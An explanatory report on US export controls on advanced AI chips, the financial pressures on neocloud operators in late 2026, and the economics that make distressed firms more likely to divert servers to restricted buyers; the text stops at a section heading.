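# Export-control diversion by financially distressed AI hardware firms, and the contract clauses that limit it

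## Controlled AI hardware, the parties to a sale, and what counts as diversion

Export-control diversion happens when a controlled item, or the use of it, goes to a destination, user or purpose that the export rules do not allow. The controlled items in artificial intelligence (AI) are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, along with the servers that hold them and the technology for designing and making them. The United States restricts their sale to China and some other countries under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It imposed the first controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year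 later.

Much of this hardware belongs to companies that borrowed to buy it. If such a company runs short of money, the highest bidder for its servers may be a buyer it cannot lawfully supply. Manufacturers and lenders try to prevent such sales with contract clauses that forbid resale, limit who may use the machines over a network, or let the seller inspect them. Export rules bind whoever holds the item, but a contract binds only its parties, and an insolvency court may decline to enforce parts of it. How the contracts and the export rules interact depends on a few legal definitions.

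### One server and the companies that handle it

Suppose a manufacturer in Texas assembles a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and sells it to a distributor in Germany. The distributor resells it to a neocloud (a company that mainly rents out AI computing capacity) in Malaysia. The neocloud has no building of its own, so it installs the server in a data centre that another firm runs near Johor Bahru. A software company in Jakarta then pays by the hour to train a model on it.

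Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, the manufacturer is the exporter, the person in the United States with authority to decide on and control the shipment out of the country. An intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, who helps deliver the goods to their recipient. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives them. If the German distributor passes the crate to a Malaysian neocloud that the manufacturer has already found as a buyer, the distributor is an intermediate consignee and the neocloud is the ultimate consignee. If the distributor buys for its own stock, it is the ultimate consignee of the first shipment and responsible for the second.

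The end user is the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. The neocloud is the end user under that wording, although the Jakarta customer uses the server in the ordinary sense and chooses what it computes. The customer never receives the server, and the data-centre operator only takes delivery of it. This difference between the defined end user and the party that controls the computing allowed a large rental business to develop, as discussed below.

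The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports and reexports. The shipment from Texas to Germany is an export. The shipment from Germany to Malaysia is a reexport because it goes from one foreign country to another. But if Germany is only a stop on the way to a Malaysian buyer, the law treats the Texas company as exporting to Malaysia from the start, whatever route the shipping papers show.

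An in-country transfer is "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country. If the neocloud sells the server to another Malaysian company, that is a transfer even if the machine stays in its rack. So is a change in what the server is used for, even if the owner stays the same. A sale of title alone, where the same company keeps running the server for the same work, seems to fall outside the definition, which is relevant to lenders who take the hardware as security.

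### Why the control stays with the item

Ordinary commercial restrictions weaken with each resale because later buyers have usually made no promise to the original seller. The EAR avoid this problem because BIS's jurisdiction applies to the item itself. The regulations cover everything physically in the United States and all US-origin items "wherever located", so the Texas server remains subject to them in Johor Bahru, in a liquidator's warehouse and anywhere it is sent afterward.

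Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and BIS relies on a foreign direct product rule to control them. A foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. "Major component" means equipment essential to production, which BIS says includes testing equipment. The advanced computing version of the rule lists the relevant chips and servers and applies to destinations worldwide. In practice, a manufacturer can hardly make a leading AI chip that falls outside the rule.

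The EAR apply as broadly to people as to goods. They define "you" as any person, including a citizen of any foreign country, and any firm or government agency. A Malaysian scrap dealer who buys the server at auction has the same duty to check for a licence requirement as the Texas manufacturer had, even if the dealer knows nothing about the original sales contract. BIS took the same approach in November 2026 when it wrote section 744.24, a new control on data centres that covers later changes of use by holders who had no part in the first sale.

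A software licence key that lets a user operate controlled hardware has the same export classification as the hardware. If an export licence requirement arises after delivery, for instance because BIS has put the user on its list of restricted companies, the supplier needs authorisation to provide the next renewal key.

An item that is subject to the EAR does not always need a licence. Whether it does depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A pencil made in Ohio, for example, is subject to the EAR but can go almost anywhere without a licence.

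### How the rules measure a chip

Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced computing chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Related ".z" entries catch products that belong under another heading, such as encryption equipment, but have the same computing performance. The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP, which the technical notes to 3A090 define as:

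**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is used.

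For the H100 in its most powerful server version, Nvidia's peak figure at 8 bits is about 1,979 trillion operations per second. (The company also advertises a number twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data; the TPP calculation leaves that out.) Halving 1,979 gives a MacTOPS of 989.5, and so:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is the same at 16 bits as at 8, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The October 2023 revision put data-centre chips under the strictest entry, 3A090.a, if their TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with enough performance per square millimetre. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold.

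Licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in an item, according to filing instructions carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors federal regulations. The eight-GPU server therefore has a TPP of 126,656. Ninety-five such servers, a modest installation by current standards, total more than 12 million, the level above which section 744.24 applies to computing power supplied to Chinese and certain other companies.

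### Who needs a licence in December 2026

The oldest part of the licensing rules is based on destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and advanced computing items need a licence for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 is a national-security list that includes China, Russia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. D:4 covers countries of concern over missile technology and has long included Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counted more than 20 of these, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Exports that need a licence can sometimes still go ahead. For example, under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS can license some H200-class chips for China, subject to conditions that include a cap at half the volume shipped for use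 in the United States.

Since 17 November 2023, a seller has also needed a licence to supply advanced computing items anywhere outside the United States to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. A sale of these items to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Hangzhou company therefore needs a licence.

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

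In the months between, some exporters wondered whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed as well, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved part of it into a section that the abandoned rule rewrote. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement had applied throughout. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) concluded that resellers must trace a customer's corporate structure as well as check its address.

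BIS added an allowance for existing installations. Until further notice, "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their equipment because of the guidance. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The word "disposal" is also unclear, but a company that wants to raise cash would be unwise to read it as permission to sell to anyone. The allowance only relieves operators of a duty to stop what they were already doing, and the same document requires a licence for a new sale to a Chinese-owned buyer.

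The newest country-based licence requirement took effect on 19 November 2026 under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Shipments of advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement excludes recipients that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, if the party making the shipment files reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the requirement as covering transactions "to or within" the five countries, so it also applies to in-country transfers. The interim rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027,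 and its details may change.

Leaving aside separate prohibitions on named companies and on military uses, the example server now stands as follows.

| Step | Name under the EAR | Is a licence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas manufacturer ships to the German distributor, for stock | Export | Only if the distributor or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Distributor ships to the Malaysian neocloud | Reexport | Yes, unless the neocloud or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the distributor files the reports |
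| Neocloud sells to another company in Malaysia; the server stays in its rack | In-country transfer | Yes, with the same exclusion for a US-headquartered buyer |
| New owner ships to Shenzhen | Reexport | Yes |

These rules make it harder for owners to sell their hardware. A Malaysian neocloud that lawfully bought its servers without a licence in October 2026 can keep using them, but it now needs a licence to sell them to a local rival. A neocloud with a US parent could buy without a licence in December, but the exclusion depends on the next recipient's headquarters, not the seller's. In both cases, some buyers who have the money can't complete the purchase quickly, which matters most to an owner who needs cash within weeks.

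### What a seller has to know

Some of these requirements depend only on facts such as the destination. Others, including section 744.24, depend on what a party to the transaction knows about how the item will be used. The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition covers both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability" of it. Investigators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

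So avoiding questions does not protect a distributor. Export lawyers use the term "red flags" for facts that suggest diversion, which a seller must resolve before going ahead. The distributor has two red flags if it learns that the Malaysian buyer has rented no data-centre space and has asked for the crates to stay sealed. Shipping without resolving them could support a finding of knowledge, even if nobody mentioned China.

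BIS has begun to apply the full definition of "knowledge". Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, examined the $140 million resolution reached in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. The BIS part of the settlement was based not only on actual knowledge but also on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability. Carlson regards this as an escalation that BIS had signalled in guidance over the preceding year. Because the case was settled, no court tested how much evidence a "high probability" requires. The case still makes information about customers, including their finances, more useful to hardware sellers. Financial trouble alone would be weak evidence of diversion, but it is harder to ignore when combined with an unexplained order or a sudden change of delivery address.

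### Three ways for a distressed firm to raise money

A distressed firm is a company that cannot pay its debts, or expects soon to be unable to, whether or not it has entered a formal insolvency process. The EAR have no lighter rules for such a company. A receiver who takes over its affairs, or a lender who seizes its servers, is a "person" like any other, and the controls still apply to the goods. The firm's saleable assets fall into three groups, which the law treats differently.

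If the servers go to another country or to a new user in the same country, the rules on reexports and in-country transfers apply directly. Selling them without a required licence is the plainest form of diversion.

A firm can also keep the servers and rent out their computing power, so that no item crosses a border. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. A neocloud in Malaysia could therefore rent computing power to a Chinese company even if it could not have sold that company a server. Section 744.24 has narrowed that gap for large volumes of computing. Whether a rental counts as diversion now depends on the customer, the size of the rental and its date.

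Finally, a firm may sell its know-how or the whole company. "Technology" in the EAR means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and it can take the form of drawings, design files or conversation. Showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An insolvent chip designer can therefore commit a violation before any sale, while bidders inspect the assets in its data room.

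The rules are less clear when the company itself is sold. Under the EAR, a transfer of ownership is itself an export only for spacecraft. If a Beijing investor rescues the Malaysian neocloud by buying its shares, the same company keeps running the servers in the same place, but its ultimate parent is now in a D:5 country. The next server it orders needs a licence under the headquarters rule. The definition of an in-country transfer, which was written with the person who uses the item in mind, does not clearly settle whether the servers it already runs have a new end user.

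## What is putting AI hardware owners under financial pressure

A Malaysian neocloud would need an investor like the one in Beijing to rescue it only if it could no longer pay for its servers. Most neoclouds buy servers with borrowed money, and the terms of that debt can cause an owner to run out of cash even if it has modern chips and paying customers.

### Borrowing against the chips

AI hardware owners often put their GPUs in a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own them. The vehicle borrows most of the purchase price, buys the chips and leases them out, and the rent repays the lenders. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes the vehicle behind Colossus 2, a computing cluster of the AI developer xAI. The vehicle has roughly $7.5 billion of equity and $12.5 billion of debt, and it leases its chips to xAI for five years.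 The lenders' security is the chips, not xAI's wider business.

CoreWeave, a large US neocloud, had $18.8 billion of debt secured on GPUs by McNulty's count in May 2026. Its total debt was $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

An August 2026 loan lets CoreWeave borrow up to $2.6 billion in instalments as it buys equipment. The loan covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs, and CoreWeave itself guarantees it, as Cape Fear Advisors reported in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026). It runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). CoreWeave will therefore need new contracts for roughly the last two years of the loan, which exposes it to whatever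 price the market then offers.

Lenders also have little idea what the chips would fetch in a sale. McNulty points out that aircraft have certified appraisers and a resale market that dates from the 1970s, while GPUs have little more than a rental index that began in 2024. A cluster's value also depends on the engineers who keep it running, since data-centre GPUs fail at a rate of about 9% a year. If those engineers leave during a financial crisis, it may be easier to sell the servers in small lots, which are also easier to ship abroad, than to find someone who can run the whole cluster.

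### When the chips lose value faster than the loan shrinks

Suppose the Malaysian neocloud buys $100 million of servers and borrows $70 million, the same share as in CoreWeave's August loan. The interest rate is 11%, the midpoint of the 7% to 15% range that Cape Fear Advisors gives for CoreWeave's loans. The neocloud repays the loan over five years in equal annual payments of $18.9 million.

The spot price of renting an H100 fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). That is about 34% a year over two years. If resale prices follow rents, the servers lost value at about the same rate.

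| End of year | Loan balance ($m) | Resale value of servers ($m) | Value minus balance ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | +30.0 |
| 1 | 58.8 | 65.6 | +6.8 |
| 2 | 46.3 | 43.0 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 28.2 | −4.2 |
| 4 | 17.1 | 18.5 | +1.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.1 | +12.1 |

For about two years in the middle of the loan, the neocloud could sell every server and still owe money. Feeley, an investment commentator, gives a gloomier example of $700 million of debt against chips worth $430 million after two years. That example leaves out any loan repayments during those two years, and regular repayments would make the gap far smaller.

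The neocloud could survive a $4 million shortfall while its customer kept paying. If the customer pays $30 million a year on a three-year contract and the servers cost $6 million a year to run, the neocloud has $24 million to cover the $18.9 million payment. By the time the contract ends, market rents have fallen by 72%, so the same servers bring in about $8.5 million, which leaves $2.5 million after running costs towards the next $18.9 million payment. The neocloud must then refinance, find cash elsewhere or sell, and a sale would not clear the debt.

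This assumes rents fall as they did for the H100. If the neocloud could renew at $30 million, it would repay the loan on time.

A company's accounts may show little sign of financial pressure, because spreading the cost of servers over more years raises reported profit in the early years without bringing in cash. Feeley notes that CoreWeave spreads the cost over six years. The neocloud Nebius lengthened its period from four years to five in January 2026.

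### Few customers and short loans

A neocloud's borrowing rate depends heavily on who its tenant is. In March 2026 CoreWeave took an investment-grade loan at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for dollar lending. For the August loan, which depends on customers with weak credit ratings or none, it paid 5.5 points above SOFR, according to Feeley. Tenants' businesses also tend to suffer when the chips lose value, so a lender who loses the rent can't count on the collateral to cover the loss.

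Much of the data center business in South-East Asia depends on one Chinese tenant, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, found that Bridge and DayOne hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and that their link to China is mainly ByteDance.

Some neoclouds have also had to borrow for short periods. Nebius considered a high-yield bond in September 2026 but dropped the plan in October and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup, as Reuters reported in *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). The loan lasts 364 days and its interest margin rises every 90 days, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Nebius therefore has less than a year to find long-term financing.

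The same publication also covers smaller companies, which are less able to absorb setbacks. ChronoScale billed $41.5 million in the quarter to 31 August 2026, but providing the service cost it $45.6 million. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, withdrew its stock-market flotation in October, with up to $550 million of advance payments for chips due by December. Nvidia was then in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus*.

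The Firmus chips are for Batam in Indonesia, one of the five countries covered by the November licence requirement. Firmus, an Australian company, could owe the money before it knows whether it will be allowed to receive the chips.

### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Credit was still getting cheaper in June. The developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to build a data centre for CoreWeave, compared with a rate of 10% the previous November, as Stan reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026).

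The market for AI debt had weakened by autumn. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 9.675% when it issued them in June and about 15% in the week to 16 October, EconoTimes reported. Yields rise when bond prices fall, and Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quoted a Reuters report that described the bonds as having reached distressed levels. Worldwide issues of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

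Even a strong tenant no longer guaranteed easy borrowing terms. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says that all four high-yield data-centre bonds since July had sold at some form of discount, compared with only three of the ten before them. Reuters found that by 9 November some lenders were reluctant to finance even deals backed by Anthropic or Google.

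Insurance rules help explain why weaker borrowers are under the most financial pressure. Life insurers are the main lenders in private debt placements for data centres, and US rules require them to hold capital against the risk of default. Feeley notes that this capital charge is 1.016% for a bond rated A-minus and 9.535%, about nine times as much, for one rated single B. A neocloud that falls below investment grade therefore loses much of its access to the largest source of long-term money.

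Borrowers with other income could still raise money. SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt for GPUs, according to its chief executive, Elon Musk, whom Feeley quotes. Musk wrote in October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and predicted widespread failures among more than 200 neoclouds. His forecast is not neutral, because he runs a company that competes with them for chips and loans. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities had warned clients about the volume of debt still to come but did not forecast a credit crunch. It also noted that large technology companies had raised tens of billions of dollars that week.

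No large neocloud appears to have defaulted or filed for insolvency by early December 2026. This is less certain for smaller ones, which can close or restructure without attracting attention. *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 23 November 2026) still treated failure as a possibility for customers to plan for. One expert in the article expected a failing neocloud's equipment to survive under a new owner, probably at a new price.

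There is therefore little direct evidence of where such a company's servers would go. Feeley's guess is based on the telecoms bust. Global Crossing said its fibre network had cost more than $15 billion to build, and in 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. Feeley expects buyers of failed neoclouds to want their sites, because a US power project typically takes about five years to connect to the grid, and to value the GPUs like ordinary inventory. Such a buyer might keep the site and sell the older chips.

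### How the November rule stranded capacity

The financial pressures described so far could affect even a neocloud that never rented to a Chinese company. The rule of 19 November 2026 added a separate problem for owners that had rented to Chinese companies, by restricting both their large rentals to these customers and their supply of new chips.

Many owners had built for those customers. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia alone attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant, or as much as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The range is wide because there is little public data on who rents the machines, which also makes the rule harder to enforce.

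Within a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relays a CNBC report based on three sources. Jack Duhamel, president of the hardware marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule. The other two said the chips had been intended for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. This evidence is thin, because Duhamel's business depends on such sales and some of the offers may not have led to sales. The report does explain why nearly new hardware was on the market.

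Other owners kept their chips and looked for new tenants. Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, said Asian neoclouds were trying to sell their surplus to US customers. Jain would not name them. In Liquid Compute's index, the price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, as The Business Times reported in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The rule can't account for the whole decline, because prices had already begun to fall in October, according to Jain.

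Suppliers also restricted access to new hardware. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to halt shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Some chip sellers told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese tenants, as Stan reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026).

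Lenders reacted before the rule took effect. On 17 November, several bankers said they had turned down or paused deals that depended on Chinese tenants (The Business Times, *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, 2026). A week later, four loans totalling $7.8 billion faced delays, further reviews or a shortage of lenders, though none had been reported cancelled (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, 2026). The largest was a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital.

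Accounts differ on one smaller loan, to the Singapore neocloud Aolani. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) says that banks had asked the company extra questions about a $480 million loan. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times, says that banks had halted about $500 million of loans to it. The difference matters because a halt could put a borrower with a payment due out of business.

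By early December lenders increasingly wanted proof of a US export licence before a borrower could draw money to buy chips, as The News International reported in *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Banks were also considering that some borrowers might never get one, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). A delayed licence is therefore a financial problem as well as a legal one, because the company may already have signed a lease and hired staff on the assumption that the loan would arrive on schedule.

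An export control can create distressed sellers. A neocloud that was solvent on 18 November could have lost its main tenant, its next shipment and its loan within two weeks. It would also need a licence to sell its servers to most local buyers. This doesn't make the rule a mistake, since it is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting these chips. But some of the owners it puts under pressure already have Chinese customers who want the hardware.

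### Short of cash or short of lawful buyers

There is also good evidence that a stranded owner can find a lawful buyer at a good price. The B300 rent was $7.19 in late November, still 58% above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Stan reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that demand far exceeded supply. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that Jensen Huang called demand from neoclouds "off the charts" in October.

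Nvidia executives have an interest in saying so, but according to Dina, the company has also put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds. That could mean Nvidia is confident in demand, or that many of its customers could not buy chips without its help. The rental price is better evidence because it comes from the market, although it covers only one new chip.

Older chips also have an open market. An IT vendor listed 9,600 Nvidia A100s and the surrounding equipment on eBay at an asking price of $60 million, or $6,250 per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. When a listing is open to the whole world, it is up to the seller to find out who the buyer is.

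Strong demand helps some owners more than others, because some are short of cash and others are short of lawful buyers. In October, CoreWeave's problem was the cost of borrowing. If it had to sell chips in the United States, it could offer them to many American companies without an export licence, and a lower price would attract more bidders. Feeley, who is pessimistic about the sector, expects neoclouds to fail because they can't refinance their loans, not because demand is weak.

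Bridge has the opposite problem. A wealthy owner may be able to fund it for several months without new tenants, but cutting the rent will not make it lawful to supply ByteDance without a licence, so Bridge needs either a licence or different customers.

The Malaysian neocloud in the worked example could face both problems at once. Three years into its loan, it owes $32.4 million, and its next payment is $18.9 million. It could sell the servers to an American buyer without waiting for a licence. If the only adequate bid came from a company in Kuala Lumpur, the sale would have to wait for a BIS decision, but the payment would still be due on the same date.

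## How financial weakness changes the decision to divert

While the Malaysian neocloud waits for a licence to sell to the company in Kuala Lumpur, a broker may offer it more money for the same servers and ask only for quick delivery. Accepting would break the law, but it might keep the neocloud in business. The temptation depends on the price, the risk of getting caught and how much the neocloud still has to lose. Economists have studied such choices since the 1960s, and a short formula captures the main idea.

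### The decision as a formula

Suppose a restricted buyer will pay D for a server and a lawful buyer will pay L. The chance that the authorities catch the seller is p, the penalty is F, and W is what the firm has left to lose. A firm that cares only about money does better by diverting the server when:

**(1 − p)D − p × min(F, W) > L**

If the sale succeeds, the firm keeps D. If the authorities catch it, it loses the server and the payment and owes the penalty as well. The term min(F, W) is the smaller of the two amounts, because a firm with $1 million left can't pay a $5 million fine. Rearranging the formula gives the highest risk of capture at which diversion still pays:

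**p < (D − L) / (D + min(F, W))**

The figures in the next table are invented and are in millions of dollars per server. The healthy firm can sell lawfully at full price and could pay a $5 million penalty. The insolvent firm must sell quickly at a 30% discount and has no assets left to pay a fine. Each of the two middle rows changes only one of these conditions.

| Firm | D | L | Collectable penalty | Diversion pays if p is below |
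|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.5 | 0.55 | 5 | 14.6% |
| Must sell at a discount, but can pay the penalty | 1.5 | 0.385 | 5 | 17.2% |
| Can sell at full price, but has nothing left to lose | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Insolvent | 1.5 | 0.385 | 0 | 74.3% |

Most of the gap between the healthy firm's limit and the insolvent firm's comes from assuming that W is zero. The discount alone raises the limit by less than 3 percentage points, while removing the penalty alone raises it by 49. A smaller discount would change little. Todd Pulvino's *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998) found that airlines short of capital sold used aircraft about 14% below the average market price. At that discount, the insolvent firm's limit is still 68%.

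Few firms have nothing at all to lose. If the firm in the last row had $1 million left per server, its limit would be 45%, and with $2 million it would be 32%. W should also include the value of future business, since a company that expects years of profit from Nvidia's next chips loses those profits if it gets caught.

The number of servers diverted also matters, because the same assets have to cover the penalty for all of them. At $550,000 each, the neocloud buys about 180 servers for $100 million, using a $70 million loan and $30 million of its own money. If it diverted one server, it could pay the $5 million penalty. If it diverted all 180, the $30 million would cover only about $167,000 per server, and its limit would rise to 57% on the day it bought them. Moving 180 servers would also attract more attention and might depress the price. Even so, a solvent company can have too little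 at stake for a large fine to deter a large diversion.

The formula assumes that a firm loses the payment if it is caught. But the firm will often have spent the money on creditors and staff long before investigators arrive. In that case, an insolvent firm gains from diverting whenever D is higher than L, however likely it is to be caught.

### Why a bigger fine does not help

The basic model comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated an offender as someone who weighs the income from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. Becker concluded that a government can catch fewer offenders and keep the same deterrent by raising the fine, which is cheaper than hiring more investigators.

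Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that this stops working when defendants are "judgment proof", meaning they have too little money to pay what a court orders. In Shavell's model, liability beyond a person's assets doesn't affect their behaviour, so judgment-proof people take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. The table's figures give the same result. Raising F from $5 million to $50 million lowers the limit from about 15% to 2% for a firm rich enough to pay, but leaves it at 74% for the insolvent firm.

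Becker and Shavell both treat the offender as a single decision-maker. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) examines how the interests of a company's owners and lenders differ. Owners of an indebted company receive whatever is left after the lenders have been repaid, and limited liability protects them if nothing is left. The owners can therefore gain from a gamble that is bad for the company as a whole, because the lenders bear much of the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting.

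Suppose the insolvent firm owes its lender $500,000 per server. A lawful sale at $385,000 leaves the owners with nothing. A diverted sale at $1.5 million leaves them with $1 million if it succeeds and no worse off financially if it fails. The owners therefore expect to gain from diversion unless they are certain to be caught. If capture were likely, the lender would much prefer the lawful sale, because it would lose its collateral if the diversion failed.

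### What a diverted server is worth

Prices reported in late 2026 suggest that D is far above L. A B300 server costs an estimated $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen, and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relayed a quote of $3 million from the South China Morning Post. The price was already high before the November rule on remote access, at $2.8 million on 9 November according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

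These are asking prices, and the goods behind the Shenzhen quotes could not be authenticated. According to 方, resellers there also said B300s had sold out and buyers who wanted immediate delivery had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. So few servers may actually sell at $3 million. But the shortage makes older chips easier to sell, and an owner several years into a loan is likely to have them.

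The original seller would receive only part of the Shenzhen price. *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经, found that companies set up abroad to pass the servers along made most of the profit, while individual brokers often made none. In early August, a buyer could order a B300 server for delivery to Shenzhen in 8 to 12 weeks at $1.35 million. By 8 September, a contract for delivery in 4 to 8 weeks was priced at 10.3 million yuan (about $1.5 million), including tax. A server already in the city might cost more than 13 million yuan, because buyers pay extra to avoid the wait and the risk that the server never arrives.

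The invented figure of $1.5 million for D is therefore close to the September contract price, but a Malaysian owner who sold to one of these companies would get less. If the owner got only $700,000, the healthy firm's limit would fall to under 3%, so even a small risk would deter it, while the insolvent firm's limit would still be 45%. A weak firm may accept a price that a strong one would refuse, which gives a broker looking for cheap supply good reason to approach the weak firm.

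Fraud further reduces the expected value of D. One broker told 财经 that an intermediary had disappeared with more than 8 million yuan a customer had paid for memory chips. A seller of smuggled servers who isn't paid can hardly sue.

The same investigation shows how rising prices make a fixed penalty ineffective. The September contract forbade the seller to resell the promised servers to anyone else and set damages of 30% of the contract price, plus a refund with interest. Another broker described what happens when a server promised at 7 million yuan can be sold for 13 million. The seller breaks the contract, pays 2.1 million in damages and is still 3.9 million better off before interest. According to this broker, the servers for sale in Shenzhen had come from such broken contracts. A manufacturer's clause against resale would have the same weakness if it set damages as a share of the original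 price.

The November rule seems to have widened the gap between D and L. 方 reports that B300 rents inside China rose almost 10% from mid-November, while US rents were falling. The gap may not last, because large Chinese technology companies have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips, and President Trump has suggested that Nvidia's current generation could go to China in two or three years, once a newer one is out. An owner who expects the gap to shrink has a reason to sell soon.

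### The penalties and the chance of getting caught

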